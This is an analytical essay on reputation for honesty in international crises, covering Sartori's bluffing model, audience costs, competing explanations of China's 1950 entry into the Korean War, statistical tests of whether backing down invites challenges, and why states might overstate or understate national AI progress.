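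In the model, only the defender's statements can convey information. The defender decides whether to fight after the challenger has attacked, and by then the challenger's value for the issue does not affect what the defender can expect from war, so hearing how much the challenger cares would not change the defender's decision. Real challengers, however, say a great deal, often before anyone has to decide whether to fight. Khrushchev was the challenger when he signaled resolve by setting a six-month deadline for a German peace treaty, so the model does not cover how much credibility he lost when the deadline lapsed.

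The defender in the model also says plainly either that it will fight or that it will not. Diplomats often say instead that an action will have serious consequences, or that their government cannot remain indifferent. If the government then does nothing, it can deny having threatened war, and its rivals may disagree about whether it bluffed. Vague language protects a state's record of honesty but weakens the threat. A government worried about its credibility might therefore speak less clearly rather than bluff less.

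Sartori's model also has an equilibrium in which challengers always ignore what defenders say, for the same reason that they ignore a defender whose bluff has just failed. If everyone expects words to mean nothing, no state gains by being honest. The theory explains how honesty can sustain itself once states expect it, but not how they come to expect it.

The assumptions that reproduce the figures in Sartori's example also allow a more honest equilibrium, in which the defender never bluffs. It threatens over any issue worth more than about 0.09 to it and always carries out the threat. Challengers believe it and attack only if they value the issue at more than 0.8, and 18 disputes in 100 end in war, the same number as when challengers ignore threats. The defender would fight almost any war to keep its complete credibility, because that is worth far more to it than partial credibility. The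 extra wars in Sartori's example therefore occur because challengers believe threats enough to make credibility worth protecting, but not enough for most threats to deter them.

In MIT's *Research & Publications*, a list of her work, Sartori warns that the mathematics in the 2002 article contains typographical errors and refers readers to the book's appendix.

### When the leader pays for the bluff

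Sartori's theory does not rely on audience costs, but the two ideas can work together. Audience costs are puzzling because it is unclear why voters would punish a leader for a failed bluff. Bluffing is sometimes good policy, and a leader who backs down may have spared the country a war it did not want, so removing him seems spiteful.

In *Honest Threats*, Guisinger and Smith (2002) offer a practical reason for voters to punish leaders caught bluffing. As in Sartori's theory, leaders keep their word so that others will believe them in later crises, and the expected gain from an honest record makes them credible. Guisinger and Smith compare a situation where the record belongs to the country, so a new leader inherits it, with one where it belongs to the leader personally.

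Replacing a leader after a failed bluff restores the country's credibility only if foreign governments attach the reputation for bluffing to the leader. If they attach it to the country, they will ignore the next leader too, and voters gain nothing from the change. In Sartori's example, being ignored for two disputes is a loss to the country equivalent to 0.11, so voters should replace the leader whenever they would lose less than that by doing so. This holds even if they are not angry and do not think the bluff was a mistake.

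A leader who knows this has more to lose by bluffing. Suppose the risk to his job raises the loss from a failed bluff to 0.2. In Sartori's model he would then bluff only over issues worth between 0.21 and 0.40, and bluffs would fall from 44 to 24 per cent of threats. Challengers would attack after about half of all threats, down from 69 per cent, and would hold back in 39 disputes out of 100 instead of 23. This agrees with Guisinger and Smith's conclusion that diplomacy is more effective when leaders are accountable at home. Wars would rise slightly, from 29 to 31.

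The heavier penalty works partly by turning bluffs into real threats. A leader for whom the issue is worth 0.5 would back down if the penalty were 0.11 but would fight if it were 0.2. In the earlier example with strong and weak states, a heavier penalty did not change how often weak states bluffed, because it never made them willing to fight. Here, every state would rather fight than back down if the penalty were high enough, so raising it makes more states willing to fight.

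McGillivray and Smith (2000) had applied similar reasoning to cooperation between states. If foreign governments punish a leader rather than the country, citizens have an incentive to replace him, because doing so ends the punishment. Where a leader is hard to remove, the same policy can lead to long periods of hostility. McGillivray and Smith quote General Wesley Clark, then NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who called it "a real political problem for the people of Yugoslavia" that world leaders did not see the country being readmitted to the European community of nations. Yugoslavs could not easily vote out President Slobodan Milošević. On Guisinger and Smith's account, autocrats should therefore be less credible, since a failed bluff is less likely to cost them their position.

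The argument depends on foreign governments giving a new leader a fresh start. They have some reason to do so if they think honesty is a matter of personal character. The fresh start is also partly self-fulfilling, like the punishment itself, because a new leader whom everyone expects to be honest has a good record to protect. If foreigners instead blame the country, or its diplomats and generals, voters lose their reason to act. Dafoe and colleagues list whom observers hold responsible as an open question.

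Secrecy also weakens the mechanism. A leader who makes a threat in private and then backs down loses credibility with one foreign government, but voters may never learn of it. Unless that government publicises the episode, the leader stays in office and continues to represent the country to a rival that no longer believes him. Voters would still have the reason Guisinger and Smith give for removing him, but they would not know it.

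## China's entry into the Korean War: one case, two explanations

Sartori and Slantchev both apply their theories to China's entry into the Korean War, but explain it differently. Sartori argues that China sincerely warned the United States to stay out of North Korea, and that Washington did not believe the warnings because China had not carried out earlier threats over Taiwan. Slantchev argues that China could have proved it was serious by showing its army, but hid the army so that it could surprise the Americans if they entered North Korea anyway.

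The war began in June 1950, when North Korea invaded South Korea. A United Nations force under the American general Douglas MacArthur came to the South's defence, originally aiming to restore the border at the 38th parallel. North Korea's border with China runs mostly along the Yalu River. China's Communist government was less than a year old and planned to invade Taiwan, where the defeated Nationalists had retreated. Two days after the North Korean invasion, President Truman ordered the US Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait.

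### What Washington could see

Slantchev uses government papers in *Military Threats* to show that American policy was cautious until mid-September. On 11 September Truman approved a policy that let MacArthur operate north of the parallel to destroy the North Korean army, but only if neither the Soviet Union nor China had sent in major forces, announced that it would, or threatened to resist.

On 15 September MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean lines, and the North Korean army soon collapsed. About five days after the landing, Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told the Indian ambassador in Beijing, K. M. Panikkar, that China would not intervene short of a world war. China then took a harder line. In a public statement on 22 September it promised to "resolutely oppose" American aggression, and Panikkar began to report that his talk with Zhou had been more threatening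 than he first thought. On 30 September Zhou declared that China would not "supinely tolerate" an invasion of its neighbours.

South Korean troops crossed the parallel the next day. On 3 October Zhou gave Panikkar the clearest warning so far, that China would intervene if American troops crossed but not if only South Koreans did. Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, agreed that going ahead carried a risk. But he thought the Chinese were taking no risk themselves, because they could disavow a private talk with an ambassador. If they wanted to join the "poker game", he said, they would have to put more on the table.

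On 7 October the UN voted for the unification of Korea and American troops crossed the parallel. Two days later the Joint Chiefs of Staff told MacArthur to continue even if he met major Chinese forces, as long as he thought he had a reasonable chance of success. On 15 October MacArthur assured Truman that a Chinese intervention would end in "the greatest slaughter". He estimated that China had about 300,000 troops in Manchuria and that no more than 60,000 of them could cross the Yalu.

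According to Slantchev, Chinese troops began to cross the next day. They marched at night over mountain roads and hid men, animals and equipment during the day. If an aircraft appeared during a march, everyone had to stand still, and officers could shoot anyone who moved. After a first clash with UN troops, the fighting died down. On the eve of MacArthur's next offensive, his headquarters estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in North Korea, when there were over 300,000.

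MacArthur attacked on 24 November with more than 440,000 troops, promising to get his men home by Christmas. The Chinese counter-attacked within days and defeated the offensive. On 28 November MacArthur reported that he faced "an entirely new war".

### A government that had threatened before

Chinese leaders had said openly that they would take Taiwan. Zhou called the Seventh Fleet's arrival an armed invasion of Chinese territory, yet China did not fight. Mao Zedong had already decided by early June to postpone the attack on Taiwan until the summer of 1951, because mobilisation was slow and the economy was weak. On 11 August he shelved the plan indefinitely. Foreign governments did not know his reasons and could see only that China had not carried out its threats.

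Sartori's theory fits this evidence well. She holds that China's warnings over Korea were clear and that American leaders understood them but wrongly took them for bluffs. China's failure to carry out its threat over Taiwan would explain why its warnings in the press, in speeches and through an ambassador all failed, and why British, Belgian, Swiss and Burmese officials, who could all see that failure, also had doubts. On this account, American leaders need not have been foolish, because it is reasonable to discount the threats of a government that has recently failed to carry one out.

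The timing fits this explanation poorly. The threats over Taiwan had already lapsed by 11 September, yet Truman's policy of that date still treated a Chinese threat alone as a reason to stop. This suggests that the main change in American thinking came after Inchon, though it is not decisive, because officials may write such a condition into a plan without expecting to believe the threat when it comes.

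The reasons American officials gave at the time for doubting China's threats also differ from Sartori's explanation. In the papers that Slantchev cites, they distrusted the messenger, noticed that Beijing was not preparing for air raids, and asked why China had not acted when its help would have mattered most. Acheson and the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, attributed China's tougher tone to disappointment at not winning a UN seat. The papers mention Taiwan mainly as something China hoped to gain by making threats. Slantchev is arguing against Sartori, so his selection of papers may understate the evidence for her explanation.

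### An army that China did not show

Thomas Schelling was puzzled that the Chinese entered North Korea "so secretly and so suddenly", as Slantchev notes. If they had wanted to stop the UN forces at Pyongyang, the North Korean capital, they could have sent troops in early and openly. MacArthur's command might then have been content with its gains and unwilling to start a second war against China. Instead, Schelling wrote, they chose an attack with "stunning tactical advantages but no prospect of deterrence".

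Slantchev argues that China hid its army because a visible one would have been vulnerable. UN aircraft controlled the sky and could have destroyed Chinese troops before they reached the front, and the United States might have sent reinforcements. By hiding its troops, China gave up a chance to deter the Americans for a better chance of beating them. Its demand was also modest, since it would have allowed South Korean troops to go north. Both choices fit the feint in his model, where a strong state asks for no more than a weak one would.

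The two explanations differ most on China's concealment of its troops. If China's only problem had been that its threats were not believed, it would have had every reason to let American pilots see its columns. Its orders to shoot soldiers who might give the columns away make sense only if it wanted to hide its strength. Concealment also explains why the Americans undercounted Chinese troops, which a record of broken threats does not.

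In his book, however, Slantchev argues that the September warnings were vague because Mao had not decided whether to fight and wanted to be able to disavow them. If China had made an open threat and the Americans had ignored it, China would have had to fight at once or back down. Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, was also afraid that his treaty with China would drag him into a war with the United States, and an open threat might have given him an excuse to abandon the treaty. By the time Mao had decided, Slantchev argues, it was too late to deter the Americans.

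Slantchev supports this with a model of military threats, into which he puts rough values for each side's forces, interests and costs:

| | September, around the Inchon landing | October |
|---|---|---|
| UN ground troops | 180,000 | 230,000 |
| Chinese and North Korean troops, American estimate | 348,000 | 300,000 |
| Chinese and North Korean troops, actual | About 400,000 | About 400,000 |
| American view of how much China cared about Korea | Moderate | Low |
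| Political cost to Truman of backing down | Moderate | High |
| Chance that an open Chinese threat would work | 80 to 100 per cent | At most about 20 per cent |

The two columns differ mainly because of the values for American beliefs and political costs, both of which Slantchev chose himself, rather than the number of troops. In the model, a September threat backed by 1.6 times as many troops as the UN had would work more than 80 per cent of the time, while an October threat backed by 1.74 times as many would work at most 20 per cent of the time. Slantchev also counts a Chinese soldier with no air support as equal to an American one. He says the exercise is not a test of his theory, and it is best read as a precise statement of his interpretation.

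For one of those values, he assumes that the Americans lowered their estimate of China's interest in Korea because China had failed to intervene when it should have. This makes his account closer to Sartori's than his criticism of her suggests, since in both Washington discounted Chinese warnings because of China's past behaviour. Sartori attributes this to China's broken threats over Taiwan, while he attributes it to China's inaction in Korea.

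The book also weakens the puzzle the article set out to solve. If China had little chance of deterring the Americans by mid-October, it gave up little by hiding its army, and the secret crossing was closer to an ordinary military surprise. The feint explains much only if an open show of force still had a fair chance of deterring them. It may have had one, since under the order of 9 October MacArthur was to continue only if he thought he could succeed. A visible army of 300,000 might have changed his mind, or that of his superiors, though his remarks to Truman suggest that he thought little of Chinese troops.

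### What the telegrams show

Much of the argument about Mao's intentions once rested on a message to Stalin dated 2 October, which the Chinese government had published and which reads in part, "We have decided to send some of our troops to Korea". But after the Soviet Union fell, researchers found a very different message in the Russian archives. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, has published translations of many Soviet documents from those archives.

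In the reply that reached Moscow on 3 October (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1950), Mao told Stalin that he had originally planned to send several divisions of volunteers when the enemy went north of the parallel, but now thought this might have "extremely serious consequences". He also pointed out that his troops were very poorly equipped. The Moscow Times' *Archives Show Stalin Urged Mao to Risk World War* quotes the scholar Alexandre Mansourov, who thought it highly unlikely that the Russian cables were fakes. Slantchev concludes that Mao never sent the Chinese version of the reply.

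Mao's position then changed several times. The Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, was divided, and Lin Biao, whose army was to do most of the fighting, declined the command. On 5 October Mao won the Politburo over. The next day he told the Soviet ambassador, Roshchin, that he fully agreed with Stalin's view of the situation, according to Roshchin (1950), in *Ciphered Telegram No. 25348, Roshchin to Filippov [Stalin]*. Filippov was Stalin's code name. Mao ordered mobilisation on 8 October, but Zhou, who had flown to the Soviet Union to ask for help, learned on the 11th that Stalin had withdrawn his promise of air support.

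On 12 October Mao wrote to Stalin that his troops had not yet moved and that he had ordered a halt to the plan to cross into Korea, according to Roshchin (1950), in *Ciphered Telegram No. 25553, Roshchin to Filippov [Stalin]*. That same day the CIA judged that China was unlikely to intervene openly in 1950, which matched Mao's orders at that point.

A day later Mao changed course again. He explained that if American troops reached the Chinese border, north-eastern China would face a constant menace, and he admitted that his colleagues had hesitated (Roshchin, 1950, *Ciphered Telegram, Roshchin to Filippov (Stalin)*). *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai* (Mao, 1950) records the Politburo's unanimous agreement that sending troops would be to China's advantage. The troops could begin by attacking South Korean units, which Mao was confident of beating, and they would go even without Soviet air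 cover.

These dates seriously weaken the claim that Washington dismissed a genuine threat. When Zhou warned Panikkar on 3 October, Mao had just told Stalin that he was not ready to send troops. The warning was therefore either a bluff or a threat that China had not yet decided to carry out, and American doubts about it were reasonable given both China's actual position and the evidence available to Washington.

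But Mao may have exaggerated his reluctance. He wanted weapons and air cover from Stalin, which gave him reason to sound unwilling to fight without them. Stalin seems to have suspected this. When Zhou told him on 10 October that China could not enter the war without Soviet support, Stalin replied that China had to fight and the Soviet Union could not. The halt of 12 October is better evidence of real doubt, because it stopped an operation that Mao had already ordered.

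### Did Mao want the war?

The historian Chen Jian argues that Mao's revolutionary aims mattered more than the security of the border, and that by autumn nothing could have kept China out. Some of the evidence supports him. China had been moving troops to Manchuria for months, and in mid-September it sent officers to Korea to prepare for future battles. The Politburo agreed to intervene on 5 October, when only South Korean troops had crossed the parallel. Eight days later Mao chose to intervene without the air cover he had asked for.

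But Chen's main evidence that Mao had decided before the Americans crossed was the published version of the 2 October telegram. In the version that Stalin received, even the original plan depended on the enemy going north. Slantchev points out that Zhou's offer to tolerate South Korean troops is also hard to explain if Mao wanted a war. If the Americans had accepted it and stayed south, China would have lost its stated reason for fighting. The halt of 12 October counts equally against the possibility, raised in Slantchev's 2008 slides, that China deliberately made its threats unconvincing to lure the United States into war.

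According to Slantchev, almost every historian thinks China would have stayed out if American forces had stopped at the parallel. The telegrams make this likely but don't prove it. American troops had been in North Korea for nearly a week by the time Mao made his final decision.

### Did Washington ignore the evidence?

Panikkar was a poor messenger. James Webb, the US under-secretary of state, called him a "dubiously reliable intermediary", and a British diplomat warned the Americans that he was volatile. Yet China had other ways to communicate. It had complained directly to the UN about American bombs falling in Manchuria, and in October it turned down an American approach, made through the Indian government, for direct talks. Distrust of Panikkar helps explain why the warning carried little weight, but not why Beijing kept using him. One reason may be that Beijing could disavow anything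 he reported.

Other scholars blame groupthink, in which close advisers suppress their doubts to preserve agreement, or similar failures of judgment. Richard Ned Lebow, for instance, argued that American leaders were remarkably insensitive to ample evidence of what China could and would do. The record for early October does not fit these explanations well. O. Edmund Clubb, the State Department's leading China specialist, wrote on 4 October that the government could not safely treat Zhou's warning as a bluff. Webb thought the only question was how far China would intervene, and the department asked its embassies to look for corroboration.

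Allied governments reached much the same conclusion as Washington without sharing its internal pressures. This is weaker evidence against groupthink than it looks, because French, Danish and Swedish officials got all their information from Panikkar. Groupthink is a more plausible explanation for American decisions in November, when the Americans knew that Chinese soldiers were in Korea and attacked anyway.

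The documents better support the view that American leaders were already set on unification, but only for the period after Inchon. Before the landing, they would have stopped for a Chinese threat. By 29 September the defence secretary, George Marshall, was telling MacArthur to feel "unhampered" about going north, and ten days later MacArthur had permission to fight Chinese units there. Republicans in Congress were demanding unification, so a retreat would have been politically damaging. Acheson knew there was a risk and was prepared to take it, as long as the Soviet Union stayed out. So a more believable warning in early October might not have stopped the advance.

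### Resolve in October, numbers in November

Sartori's explanation and Slantchev's can both be partly true, because Washington made different mistakes at different times. In early October it was unsure whether China would fight, and a Chinese reputation for bluffing could have affected its judgment. By late November Chinese troops had fought UN forces, so China's willingness to fight was no longer in doubt. But the Americans underestimated the size of the Chinese force, largely because China had concealed it.

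Each explanation is weaker if it covers only its own moment in the crisis. Sartori's would then apply to a warning that China may not yet have meant, and Slantchev's to a period when revealing the army would probably not have stopped the Americans, although it might have made them advance more carefully.

The two explanations could also reinforce each other, since a government that expects nobody to believe its threats loses less by hiding its army. None of the telegrams discussed here shows Mao reasoning this way. He also had other motives for secrecy. Calling the soldiers volunteers and keeping them out of sight made the United States less likely to bomb China, and Stalin feared that such bombing would bring his treaty with China into force. The October Politburo meetings that settled China's entry into the war appear to have left no official record beyond a list of who attended, so nobody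 can say whether the leaders considered letting the Americans see the army.

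## Does a reputation for honesty restrain bluffs and feints alike?

Sartori argues that Washington dismissed China's warnings over Korea in 1950 because China had not carried out its earlier threats over Taiwan. This explanation assumes that rivals notice when a state backs down from a threat, remember it, and believe the state less the next time. If they don't, the wish to keep a reputation for honesty restrains nobody. If they do, that wish may discourage bluffs but won't necessarily discourage states from feigning weakness, because a rival that stops believing a state's claims to be weak will treat it as strong, and some states would welcome that.

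### What happens to states that back down

Sartori tested her theory against the record of international disputes in two chapters of her 2005 book. In the first, she examined whether a defender's reputation for honesty affects how disputes escalate, and in the second, whether it affects states' decisions to start militarised disputes and to attempt deterrence. She presents the results as evidence that honesty matters.

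A test of whether a reputation for honesty matters has to separate honesty from resolve, because a failed bluff damages a state's reputation for both. It is useful to compare caught bluffers with states that gave way without having threatened anything. If honesty matters, rivals should take the next threat from those states more seriously than one from a caught bluffer, but if only resolve matters, they should treat the two alike.

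Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016), in *What American Credibility Myth?*, summarise their broad statistical study of whether backing down has consequences. The study does not compare bluffs with feints. They used records of 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001, including threats and border violations as well as battles. For each pair of countries in each year, they noted whether the first started a dispute with the second. A country scored 1 in the year after it yielded without using force, and the score fell by a tenth every year until it reached zero. They checked whether countries with higher scores attracted more challenges, allowing for military strength, distance, alliances, democracy and the country's number of recent disputes.

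| What the country did the year before | Later challenge | Likelihood, compared with a country that had not done so for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Yielded in a dispute | From any country | More than twice as high |
| Yielded in a dispute | From countries other than the one it yielded to | About 60 per cent higher |
| Yielded over territory | Over territory | More than 15 times as high |
| Yielded over something else | Over territory | No clear difference |
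| Fought and won | From any country | About a third lower |

Most pairs of countries have no dispute in a typical year, so even twice the usual risk is small. Unresolved quarrels probably partly explain the figure for territory, since a country that gives up a province usually still has the same neighbour with the same ambitions. But they do not easily explain the 60 per cent figure, which concerns countries that only watched.

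Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, whose work Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo had criticised, replied in War on the Rocks that it is not clear their tests measure reputation for resolve. The tests use the outcomes of earlier disputes, not what rivals concluded from them. Decline might lead a country to yield often and also attract challengers. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo allowed for this with a broad index of population, economy and armed forces, but that index would miss a loss of nerve or poor morale.

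Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a country that had backed down was as likely to face a challenge under a new leader as under the old one. If reputations for honesty work the same way, voters can do little to restore their country's credibility by replacing a leader who bluffed, contrary to what Guisinger and Smith argued.

Laboratory games avoid some of these problems because the experimenter sets the incentives. In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (2011), Tingley and Walter varied the number of opponents a defender would face in turn. Players generally built reputations for toughness when they had reason to and benefited from doing so, though some ignored the incentive. In their other experiment, on costless threats, the threats deterred opponents in the early rounds. These results show that people can use threats and reputations this way when small sums of money are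 at stake, but governments have more to lose and more ways to find out what a rival will do.

### Leaders who do not mention the past

According to NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, scholars revised the conventional view of reputation in the 1990s and 2000s. These sceptics were reacting to Cold War theorists such as Schelling, who had thought that retreating in one place would encourage challenges everywhere.

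In *Reputation and international politics* (1996), Mercer compared deterrence theory with an account from social psychology in a series of crises before the First World War, and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. The psychological account holds that people attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. If an enemy stands firm, its rival concludes that it is stubborn by nature. If it retreats, the rival assumes it had no choice that time, so it does not gain a reputation for weakness. Applied to bluffing, this would remove most of Sartori's penalty, because the government that calls a bluff has just got what it wanted. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that backing down emboldens the opponent who benefited more than it emboldens anyone else, which counts against this part of the argument.

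Daryl Press (2005) argued that leaders judge a threat by a "current calculus" of power and interests, as Sartori (2016) describes it in *International Reputation with Changing Resolve*. Press studied how Nazi leaders judged their opponents in the 1930s and how American leaders judged the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and found no evidence that either group relied on the other side's past retreats.

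During the Berlin crisis, Khrushchev let his first deadline for a German peace treaty lapse in 1959 and set another in June 1961. If the first failed threat had made the second worthless, Kennedy could have ignored it. Instead he asked Congress for more money and troops. His response fits Press's argument better than Sartori's, though it doesn't refute hers, since her model doesn't cover threats by a challenger like Khrushchev. A government may also prepare for a threat it only half believes if the alternative is being caught unready in a nuclear crisis.

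Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think the sceptics were wrong to judge reputation by what leaders discuss during a crisis. Leaders' views of how much the other side cares about the issue may come from its past behaviour even if nobody mentions it, and by then they also have fresh evidence from talks and troop movements. Reputation should matter more beforehand, when a government is deciding whether to start a crisis. In 1982, for example, Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, reasoned from Britain's record in Suez in 1956 and in Rhodesia that it would negotiate over the Falkland Islands and not fight. Argentina invaded, and Britain went to war to retake the islands.

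The first answer makes the theory hard to test from documents. If documents in which leaders mention the past support the theory, and documents in which they mention only interests are compatible with it, the archives can't count against it. Tests of the theory therefore have to rely mainly on statistical evidence.

Sartori's 2016 paper partly reconciles the two sides. She models two successive disputes in which a defender's resolve carries over only partly from the first to the second. If it hardly carries over, challengers learn nothing useful from the past, as Press would expect. If it carries over to a moderate degree, a defender that stands firm is more likely to be left alone. Reputations also fail to form when resolve is almost permanent. Challengers can learn from a defender standing firm only if irresolute defenders accept a poor offer and so reveal themselves. A defender that expects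 to stay irresolute would lose so much by revealing this that the challenger will not offer enough to make up for it.

### When a retreat makes the next stand firmer

Robert Jervis suggested that a state that has backed down may be more likely to stand firm the next time, because a second retreat would be too damaging. If rivals expected this, a failed bluff would make the state's next threat more believable, and the fear of losing a reputation for honesty would no longer discourage bluffing.

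In Sartori's model, the answer depends on her assumption that nothing a caught bluffer does can shorten the period in which challengers ignore it. Because fighting cannot restore its reputation any sooner, a caught bluffer fights less often than an honest defender, and challengers are right to expect this.

Jervis's state behaves differently because a second retreat would harm it more than the first. In Sartori's example, if the penalty for a second failed bluff were 0.3 instead of 0.11, the defender would carry out its threat over any issue worth more than 0.2, which covers 80 per cent of disputes. The disagreement is therefore about whether the penalty grows with each failure.

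There is some evidence that a reputation for honesty restrains both bluffs and feints. Clare and Danilovic found that among long-standing rivals, countries that had backed down were more likely to start the next dispute, as one would expect if they were trying to repair their reputations. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo guarded against this effect by counting only the disputes that other countries started.

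Russia gave way to Austria and Germany over Bosnia in 1909, but five years later it mobilised. Jagow expected another retreat in July 1914, predicting only "blustering" from St Petersburg. His stated reason was that Russia's army was not ready, which is closer to Press's calculus than to a judgment of Russian honesty. Berlin discounted the warning, as Sartori would predict of a rival that remembered 1909, while Russian leaders felt unable to retreat again, as Jervis would predict. Both effects can operate at once, which makes war more likely than either would alone.

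### Bluffs that nobody catches

Of every 100 defenders in Sartori's example, 33 bluff. Challengers attack 23 of them, exposing their bluffs, and the other 10 succeed. Another 13 defenders make real threats that succeed, so 10 of the 23 successful threats are bluffs, and outsiders can't tell which. A researcher would count the 10 successful bluffers as honest, if they appeared in the data at all, since a dispute in which the challenger does nothing may leave no record.

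The effect of honesty is harder to detect because the supposedly honest group includes successful bluffers. This is less of a problem for the theory, since rivals can't punish a bluff they don't know about. But it does change what the theory predicts, because a penalty that falls only on failed bluffs gives a state confident of success no reason to hold back.

Researchers disagree even about the recorded cases. Fearon (2002) recounts a dispute over crises in which one state threatened to defend another from attack. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 58 such crises and judged that the threat had worked in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, using the same definition, accepted only 10 of the 58 as genuine cases and found at most two successes.

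The recorded crises are also unrepresentative, because in each one the challenger went ahead despite what it knew about the defender. In Sartori's example, challengers who attack after a threat from an honest defender value the issue at about 0.65 on average, compared with about 0.55 for those who attack a defender whose threats they ignore. An honest defender is thus attacked less often, but by more determined opponents, and someone studying how crises end could easily conclude that honesty had not helped it.

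### What a state loses by feigning weakness

Sartori's model does not cover a state caught pretending to be weak, because a defender that says it will not fight gives up the issue, so no state can deny its strength and then fight. Slantchev's model ends with a single war, so it has no later dispute in which a rival could take revenge. Any estimate of what such a state would lose is therefore an inference, but the earlier examples give a rough idea.

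Suppose a state has surprised its rival once and the two meet in a new dispute. The rival no longer treats a modest demand as a sign of weakness, and its distrust gets the state better terms. In Slantchev's example with a costly war, the rival would still see a 40 per cent chance that the state is strong after a low demand. It would therefore arm before fighting, which is expensive, so it would concede up to 0.57 to avoid a war, compared with 0.525 if the demand had reassured it.

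In this kind of bargaining, a reputation for hiding strength hurts a strong state very little. When war is not very destructive, the state does lose the chance of another surprise, but its average payoff falls at worst from about 0.55 to 0.53, which is what it would get by fighting a prepared enemy.

A reputation for dishonesty does far more harm when the rival responds to strength by attacking. In the earlier example of a secret weapons programme, a record of concealment could make the rival suspicious enough to attack a silent state, even one with no programme. The state could not bargain its way out either, because the rival would make concessions only in return for a promise not to build, and it would have no reason to believe that promise.

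Iraq suffered from a reputation for dishonesty. It denied until 1995 that it had ever produced biological weapons agents, and then admitted that it had. When it later said truthfully that it had no banned weapons, few governments believed it.

The same exposure can give threats more weight. By March 1935 Britain knew that Germany had been building aircraft in secret, so it could not easily dismiss Hitler's false claim to have caught up with the Royal Air Force. China's warnings also carried more weight after Korea. In 1965 it again warned the United States through intermediaries, this time over Vietnam, and the Johnson administration, with Korea in mind, kept its ground troops out of the North. But China had also fought the United States for nearly three years in Korea. That fighting may explain American caution better than the surprise of China's intervention, and the two are hard to separate,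 since a state that feigns weakness usually reveals its strength by fighting.

But a believable threat can still fail. Cebul and his co-authors cite a study of 15 prominent American attempts at coercion that found no complete success, although the United States had the power to carry out its threats. Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that Saddam Hussein believed the United States would act against him and resisted anyway. According to *Goliath's Curse (2010)*, one reason is that strong states tend to underestimate how much a target fears a reputation for giving in, and so offer it too little in return.

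Another likely reason is that a threat works only together with a promise to stop if the target complies. Suppose a state demands something worth 0.2 to its target, and refusing would certainly bring a war that left the target 0.3 worse off. The target should comply if no further demand will follow. If it thinks a second demand of the same size is more likely than not, it expects to lose more than 0.3 by complying and would rather fight at once. A state known for hiding its strength gives its targets reason to expect that second demand, so its promise to stop is less believable even though its threat carries more weight.

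Mercer's psychology suggests that governments might punish feints more harshly than bluffs, although the usual assumption is that bluffs do more damage to a state's reputation. A rival that calls a bluff is pleased with the result and attributes the threat to circumstances, while a rival taken by surprise is furious and blames the enemy's character. This is only an extension of his argument, and the studies described here can't test it. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data show who yielded and who won, but not what a country had let others believe about its army. In Tingley and Walter's games, players try to keep opponents out, so looking weak only invites them in.

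A proper test would start with cases in which an attack, a defector or a satellite photograph revealed a state's hidden strength. It would then compare how rivals responded to that state's next reassurance and next threat with how they responded to reassurances and threats from equally strong states that had hidden nothing. Cases without a war would be the most useful, because fighting would not also have influenced the rivals' responses.

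### Lying and keeping quiet

A state can mislead its rival without saying anything untrue. In *Why Leaders Lie* (2011), John Mearsheimer distinguished lying from concealment, in which a government withholds what it knows. He found surprisingly few cases of leaders lying to other governments and thought they lied more readily to their own people. He argued that governments rarely trust one another on security, so a lie between them is unlikely to work, whereas most citizens are inclined to believe their leaders.

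Sartori would expect such lies to be rare, but Mearsheimer explains their rarity without reputation. He argues that leaders seldom lie because lies seldom work, while she argues that they refrain so that others will keep believing them. A lie is more likely to work on a government that trusts the liar, so Mearsheimer's reasoning implies more lies between friendly governments than between enemies. Sartori's implies fewer, provided that the friends expect to deal with each other for a long time and have more trust to lose.

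Neither account gives a state much reason to avoid feints, because most feints don't involve a lie. Slantchev's strong state feigns weakness only by asking for less than it could. Japan did not have to deny in 1904 that its army had improved, because Russia never thought to ask. Vague statements are nearly as safe. Trager points out that Germany's reply to Russia in 1876 was so noncommittal that no one could have caught Germany bluffing. A state that never says it is weak keeps its record of truthful statements, even if its rival feels deceived.

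A reputation for honesty is likely to restrain bluffs much more than feints when a state can hide its strength by saying nothing and its rivals respond to suspected strength by conceding more. It restrains both when the state has to make statements about its own weakness and needs others to believe them. For example, a government under an arms inspection agreement must regularly declare what it does not have, and one false declaration can make its rivals doubt all the true ones. A government that needs others to trust its promises is in a similar position. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo report that countries that keep their alliance commitments attract more partners and get better terms from them, so a state that wants allies has some reason to avoid a reputation for either kind of deception.

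## Reasons to overstate or understate national AI progress

Governments cannot count AI strength the way they used satellites to count Soviet missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong, so governments are likely to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power. Firms also keep their newest systems to themselves for a while, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical study of AI competition, assumes that outsiders can observe a firm's internal progress only after a delay. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) warns that people with only public information probably have a flawed picture.

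A state can therefore have private information about its AI and gain by misstating it. Some formal work does not allow for this. For example, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) states that its model omits each side's uncertainty about how far ahead or behind it is. The older bargaining models fit AI competition unevenly, mainly because they end in a settlement or a war, while AI competition goes on for years. They are most useful where a rival's belief leads to a definite response, such as an export ban, a spending programme or an attack.

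### Reasons to overstate

A state's boasts about AI often reach investors and other governments as well as its rival. Investors put money into firms they expect to win, and governments choosing whose chips and models to build on would rather not depend on a country that is falling behind. A state can gain from both even if its rival doesn't believe the boast. Crisis-bargaining models leave out this motive, which may well be the most common one, because the rival is usually the only audience in them.

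Bargaining over chips fits the standard view better. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Suppose the restrictions cost American sellers 0.1 and are worth 0.3 to the United States if China has no good substitute, but only 0.05 if it has one. The United States would then want a concession worth at least 0.2 before lifting the restrictions if China has no good substitute, but would gain by lifting them without any concession if it has one. China therefore has reason to exaggerate how well it can do without the chips.

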